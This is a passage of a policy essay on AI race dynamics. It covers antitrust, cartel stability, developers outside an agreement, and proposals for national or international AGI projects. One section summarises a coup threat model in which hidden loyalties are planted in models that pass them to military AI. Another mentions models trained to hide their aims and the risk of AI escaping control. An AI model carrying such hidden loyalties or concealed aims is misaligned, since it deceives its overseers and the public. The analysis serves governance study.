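| Parties | Longest delay before cheating pays | Chance that everyone complies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8 years | 86% |
| 5 | 2.1 years | 77% |
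| 7 | 1.5 years | 70% |
| 10 | 1 year | 60% |

These delays are far too long for frontier AI. A cartel can punish a cheater by cutting prices, but a developer that gains a year's lead may secure an advantage that its rivals can never reverse. Inspectors would need to detect a secret training run within weeks or months. This would be easier with fewer developers, but a central auditor would also help. If every company inspected every other, three companies would form three pairs and ten would form 45, whereas a single auditor would have only ten companies to inspect.

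Laboratory experiments support the idea that small groups cooperate more easily. The economists Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler (2004) had people play companies that chose how much to produce, without talking to one another. Pairs sometimes limited production to raise their profits, but groups of four or five did not. Miguel Fonseca and Normann (2012) let some groups exchange messages and found that this raised profits most in medium-sized groups, because pairs could often cooperate without talking and large groups struggled to cooperate even when they could talk.

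Records of real cartels are less clear. George Hay and Daniel Kelley (1974) found that most of the price-fixing cases they studied involved ten companies or fewer, and that the larger groups often relied on a trade association. But they studied only cartels that prosecutors had caught, which may leave out very small groups that didn't need the meetings and messages that leave evidence. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow (2006), who reviewed many studies, found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within one. They found no simple link between how concentrated an industry was and how well its cartels succeeded. New competitors and changing market conditions caused cartels more problems than cheating did, and cartels with flexible organisations survived longer.

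Going from seven developers to five would therefore help a little, but good inspection would probably help more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could help organise it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share some safety information through the Forum. It does not include xAI or any start-up, so it would have to expand before it could monitor an agreement covering the whole frontier.

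Under the antitrust guidelines that the agencies withdrew in 2024, a joint research venture was presumptively lawful if at least three independent rivals outside it were capable of similar research and had a reason to do it. With *N* comparable developers, the largest qualifying venture therefore had *N* − 3 members. A venture of four of today's seven developers would have qualified, but if only the three leaders counted as comparable, no venture between them would have. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, suggests that new guidelines should again presume that research ventures are lawful unless they come close to a monopoly or duopoly.

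Such a presumption would work well for joint safety research, which can be useful even if some developers stay out. It would work poorly for a slowdown, because a collaboration is most likely to be lawful when several rivals stay outside it and keep competing, and a slowdown works best when every developer joins.

### Developers that do not sign

An agreement between companies binds only those that join it. Outsiders can take advantage of the members' restraint, as they do with cartels. In the Cournot model used earlier, suppose that *k* of *n* identical companies act as one seller to hold back output. Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds (1983) showed that they gain only if

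(*n* + 1)² > *k*(*n* − *k* + 2)²

If the seven developers near the frontier were identical, the four in the Buist case would lose 36% of their combined profit by holding back, because the other three would expand. If all six American developers joined and only Moonshot stayed out, the six would gain about 19%. The loss for the four counts somewhat against the suspicion that their slowdown would be a disguised, profitable cartel. But the seven are not identical. Customers who need the best model cannot yet get an equal one from Amazon or Moonshot, so the leaders could hold back for a while without losing all of those customers.

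How long they could do so depends on the size of their lead. If an outsider keeps its current pace and the leaders slow to a fraction *s* of theirs, then

time to catch up = lead / (1 − *s*)

Moonshot, with its 93-day lag, would catch up in about three months if the leaders stopped, six months if they went at half speed, and a year if they went at three-quarters speed. These estimates are probably low, because Moonshot and other Chinese developers learn from the leaders' methods and, if Anthropic's accusations are right, train on answers from the leaders' models. A slower frontier would give them less to copy, and export controls limit their compute. But an agreement lasting several years would need to include them or keep them well behind.

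Outsiders can end an agreement, as they did in the vitamin C market. Four European and Japanese producers fixed prices and shared out sales from 1991, but Chinese companies expanded until the cartel broke down in 1995. Chinese producers later formed a cartel of their own. American buyers sued them and won a $147 million judgment, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 because Chinese law had required the companies to fix prices.

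That ruling suggests that a slowdown ordered by governments would be safer under US antitrust law than one negotiated by companies. It would also be more likely to cover Chinese developers, which have no obvious reason to follow a private agreement among American rivals. Anthropic said in June that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check one another. Moonshot could hardly let foreign inspectors into its data centres without Beijing's permission, and the Trump administration has so far wanted American developers to outpace China rather than slow down with it.

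## Whether to merge frontier work into one project

If frontier developers merged into one project, they would have no one to race and would not need a pact to slow down. In the racing models, a single developer takes by far the most care. But no competitor could check what the project was doing, and the people running it might control the most powerful technology in the world. Proposals for a single project differ mainly in who would be in charge.

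### A national project

The best-known plan is in *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's, so the plan need not mean outright nationalisation.

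The essay is mainly a forecast, but Aschenbrenner also defends the idea. He thinks start-ups cannot protect superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what would be the world's most powerful weapon.

The idea has had some official support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2024 recommendation to Congress from its US-China commission for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Two government programmes since then do not merge any developers. The Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, divides $5 billion among 278 research projects, an average of about $18 million each, according to Stan (2026) in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The "Super Intelligence Force", which President Trump announced in October, has the job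 of coordinating among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*.

A private merger of the leading developers would almost certainly be presumed illegal under the merger guidelines. The government has other ways to combine their work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the supply of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Using the Act this way might amount to a ban on frontier training outside the project.

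Another part of the Act gives companies a defence against antitrust suits for carrying out voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. Officials used this provision in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate. It might also protect an agreement to slow AI development, if an administration were willing to sponsor one. But the provision only covers agreements, so a permanent merger would probably need its own law. A laboratory that the government owned outright might avoid antitrust liability, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that the Postal Service was not liable because it is part of the government.

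### An international laboratory

The usual model for an international project is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which twelve European governments founded in 1954. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has compared the EU's gigafactory programme to a CERN for AI, but the programme has seven sites with many users rather than one laboratory. *An international project to develop AGI*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a project closer to CERN. The paper includes a draft treaty and tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable. Forethought presents the paper as unfinished work that it does not plan to continue.

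CERN is an awkward model for a joint AGI laboratory because its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. An AGI laboratory that published everything would help terrorists and hostile states along with everyone else. A joint laboratory would need shared funding like CERN's, but it would also need the secrecy of a weapons programme.

Companies that joined would also need permission under several countries' competition laws, because US approval does not bind EU or UK regulators. A treaty could require each member to grant that permission. If China stayed out, the project would be a Western one with more partners, and the race with China would continue.

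### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, describes a more modest route to a single project. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be that project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI, so it would be hard to force OpenAI to keep its charter's promise to help that rival. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, does not repeat the promise. He expects only periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. The charter was still on OpenAI's website after those principles appeared. But OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls a future with broadly distributed power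 the safer one, which is hard to reconcile with helping the leader finish first.

OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But its charter says the details would be settled in "case-by-case agreements", and an agreement by one rival to stop competing with another looks like an illegal division of the market. A merger would also be difficult. If OpenAI has 60% of consumer AI services, as Frazier estimates, buying a rival with just 1% would raise the HHI by 2 × 60 × 1 = 120 points, enough to trigger the presumption.

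### What one Western project would change

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, compares a single project with several. It concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging would probably do more harm than good.

They expect a merger to reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete for computing time and credit, and regulation could slow companies that stay separate. A merger would also remove rivals' reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. How much a merger helps therefore depends on how well the government would otherwise regulate. Someone who expects no useful regulation has a much stronger reason to want a merger.

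Merging could lengthen or shorten the West's lead over China. Pooling compute might lengthen it, giving the West more time to pause when the work became dangerous. But China might centralise its own work in response, and a merged project might suffer from bureaucracy and a shortage of new ideas. Politicians who created the project to beat China might also refuse to let it pause.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on China's response. Suppose that three equal American developers pool their compute, and that speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes. The merged project then moves 1.73 times as fast as each did alone. If it starts three months ahead and works for a year, it can then pause for this long before China catches up:

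| China's speed after the merger | Longest safe pause after a year |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11.8 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 3.9 months |
| 1.73 times as fast | 1.7 months |

Without a merger, the pause would last three months if both sides kept their present speed. The merger therefore shortens the pause if China speeds up by more than about 59%. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a Western crash programme might prompt China to start racing.

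Merging would also affect the risk that a model's weights are stolen. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection. If three developers each faced an independent 10% chance of theft in a year, the chance that at least one lost its weights would be about 27%. A single project would lower that risk even if its own chance of theft were 25%, more than twice that of each separate developer.

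A merged project would also be a more tempting target, and China might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more to keep weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China. Aschenbrenner doubts that private companies can withstand a determined Chinese effort, while Forethought thinks the government could secure several projects or force them to secure themselves. This is probably the most important factual disagreement between them.

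Forethought opposes a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. A merger would remove the outsiders best able to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models to the public. It would also strengthen developers' ties to the government, because a president can supervise one project far more closely than five. A law could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and could ban the project from lobbying or buying media companies. But officials can abandon such a policy, so it is less reliable than competition, which forces companies to keep selling good products to survive.

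This conclusion depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. The authors put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10%. Suppose that a merger removed a fifth of that risk, and that losing control to AI and losing it to a dictator would be equally bad. At a 10% risk, the merger would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a dictatorship by less than 2 percentage points. At a 50% risk, the limit would be 10 points.

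### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Dictators have always needed other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay, and employees can warn the press. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check by doing those people's jobs.

A leader might openly demand AI workers that obey only him. A chief executive might order AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on until it reached systems the army used. A small group might also keep the best hacking, strategy and weapons-design abilities for itself.

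Any of these advantages could lead to a coup. The group could command the army's robots, hack them, or secretly build its own drones. A head of state could also use superior AI advice and surveillance to weaken courts and opponents until nobody could object. The plotters would not need to control the whole army. In 1967, 60 soldiers removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

A single developer makes some of these steps much easier than others:

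| Step | Effect of having only one developer |
|---|---|
| Replace a company's staff with obedient AI | Small; any chief executive could try it |
| Hide a loyalty in new models | Large; no outsider has the skill to find it |
| Keep the best abilities secret | Large; no competitor pushes the developer to sell them |
| Get compromised models into the army | Large; every system has the same source |
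| Make military AI obey the president personally | Moderate; the president has only one supplier to pressure |
| Build weapons in secret | Large if the developer is far ahead |

Having several suppliers protects an army only if the honest systems can resist the compromised ones. If each supplier has an independent 5% chance of being disloyal, going from one supplier to three raises the chance that at least one is disloyal from 5% to 14%, but lowers the chance that all are disloyal from 5% to about one in 8,000. The higher chance of having one disloyal supplier matters because a small force can be enough for a coup if the rest of the army stands aside, as Dahomey's president found.

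Davidson and colleagues describe how a coup might work, but they don't estimate how likely one is or how many leaders would try. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but the deceptions were basic and easy to discover. Most of the routes to a coup also require armies to give autonomous systems real fighting power.

Competition law would struggle to stop a private developer on this path, because a monopoly gained fairly is legal and cases take years. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. At that speed, the outcome could be settled while a court was still hearing arguments about how to define the market.

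### Whether one project would be easier to watch

Aschenbrenner replies that the government is the safest place for such power, and argues that nobody would control nuclear weapons by letting many companies own them. He says courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the US government for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies failed the first time they were tested. Inspectors would also have only one project to understand.

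The Manhattan Project is weak support for this argument. Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that Congress and even the vice-president did not know about it, and suggests that the Senate should confirm key officials next time. In fact, the War Department told a few congressional leaders in 1944 because it needed money. But Harry Truman, who as a senator had investigated military waste, agreed in 1943 to stop asking about the project. He received a full briefing only in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. Soviet spies were working inside the project by then, so its secrecy had hindered American oversight more than Soviet espionage.

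Congress set up permanent intelligence committees in the 1970s, after investigators uncovered assassination plots and illegal surveillance. The committees still depend on agencies to tell them the truth. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence told senators that the National Security Agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the agency was collecting their phone records. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that CIA staff had improperly accessed computers that Senate investigators were using to study the CIA's interrogation programme.

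Congress oversaw the nuclear programme more effectively after the war. From 1946 the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed", and the committee became one of the most powerful in Congress. It also enthusiastically promoted the nuclear industry. Specialist staff and a legal right to information can make oversight of a secret programme effective, but they do not guarantee that overseers stay independent.

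*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The comparison may make an AI project look easier to oversee than it would be. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, any of whom might have talked, while an automated laboratory might need very few. Inspectors would also need AI about as good as the project's own to look for hidden loyalties. If there were no other developer, they might have to borrow that AI from the project itself.

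Private companies can keep secrets from Congress too, and voters cannot remove their chief executives. The claim that one project would be easier to oversee is therefore strongest when the alternative is unregulated companies. Davidson and colleagues would avoid a single project unless other dangers made it necessary. If a government created one anyway, they would want legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it, and several companies to sell its models.

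### Three to five developers under common rules

Three to five separate developers under common rules might be almost as safe as one project, with much less concentration of power. In Gan's model, three developers under a common rule are about as safe as a single one. The rules would have to prevent racing, because having few developers would not be enough to prevent it. The developers would monitor one another. Since seven developers are already near the frontier, a government could write such rules without arranging any mergers.

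Forethought suggests requiring several projects to get a central body's approval before training significantly more capable models. It also describes a compromise in which one project does the basic training and safety testing, then shares models nearly as capable as its best with companies that adapt and sell them. Customers would have a choice of sellers, but perhaps none of those companies could train a replacement or properly audit the original.

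Separate developers can check one another only if they stay close in capability. Forethought proposes requiring the leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Effective compute also counts improvements in training methods. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year and better methods triple its effect each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a tenfold gap represents about ten months of progress. Moonshot's lag is already much shorter than that, so the rule would do little today. It would matter if one developer automated its research and suddenly pulled away. Congress would have to impose the rule, because a court could not order a company that had broken no law to make such sales.

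The developers would also have to be independent of one another, unlike Anthropic, which relies on xAI's owner for much of its compute. Five companies that all rely on the same government contracts might give in to the same president. Each would need strong protection against theft, and the rules would have to cover foreign developers close enough to catch up.

The body that approved training runs would hold great power. A president who controlled it could hold back four developers and let a loyal fifth go ahead, which would recreate most of the danger of a single project. Approval would be safer if it needed the consent of officials the president could not dismiss, and if the legislature and rival developers could see the reasons for each decision. But a developer would have to reveal some of its plans to explain why it wanted a larger model, and its rivals could use that information to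 race.
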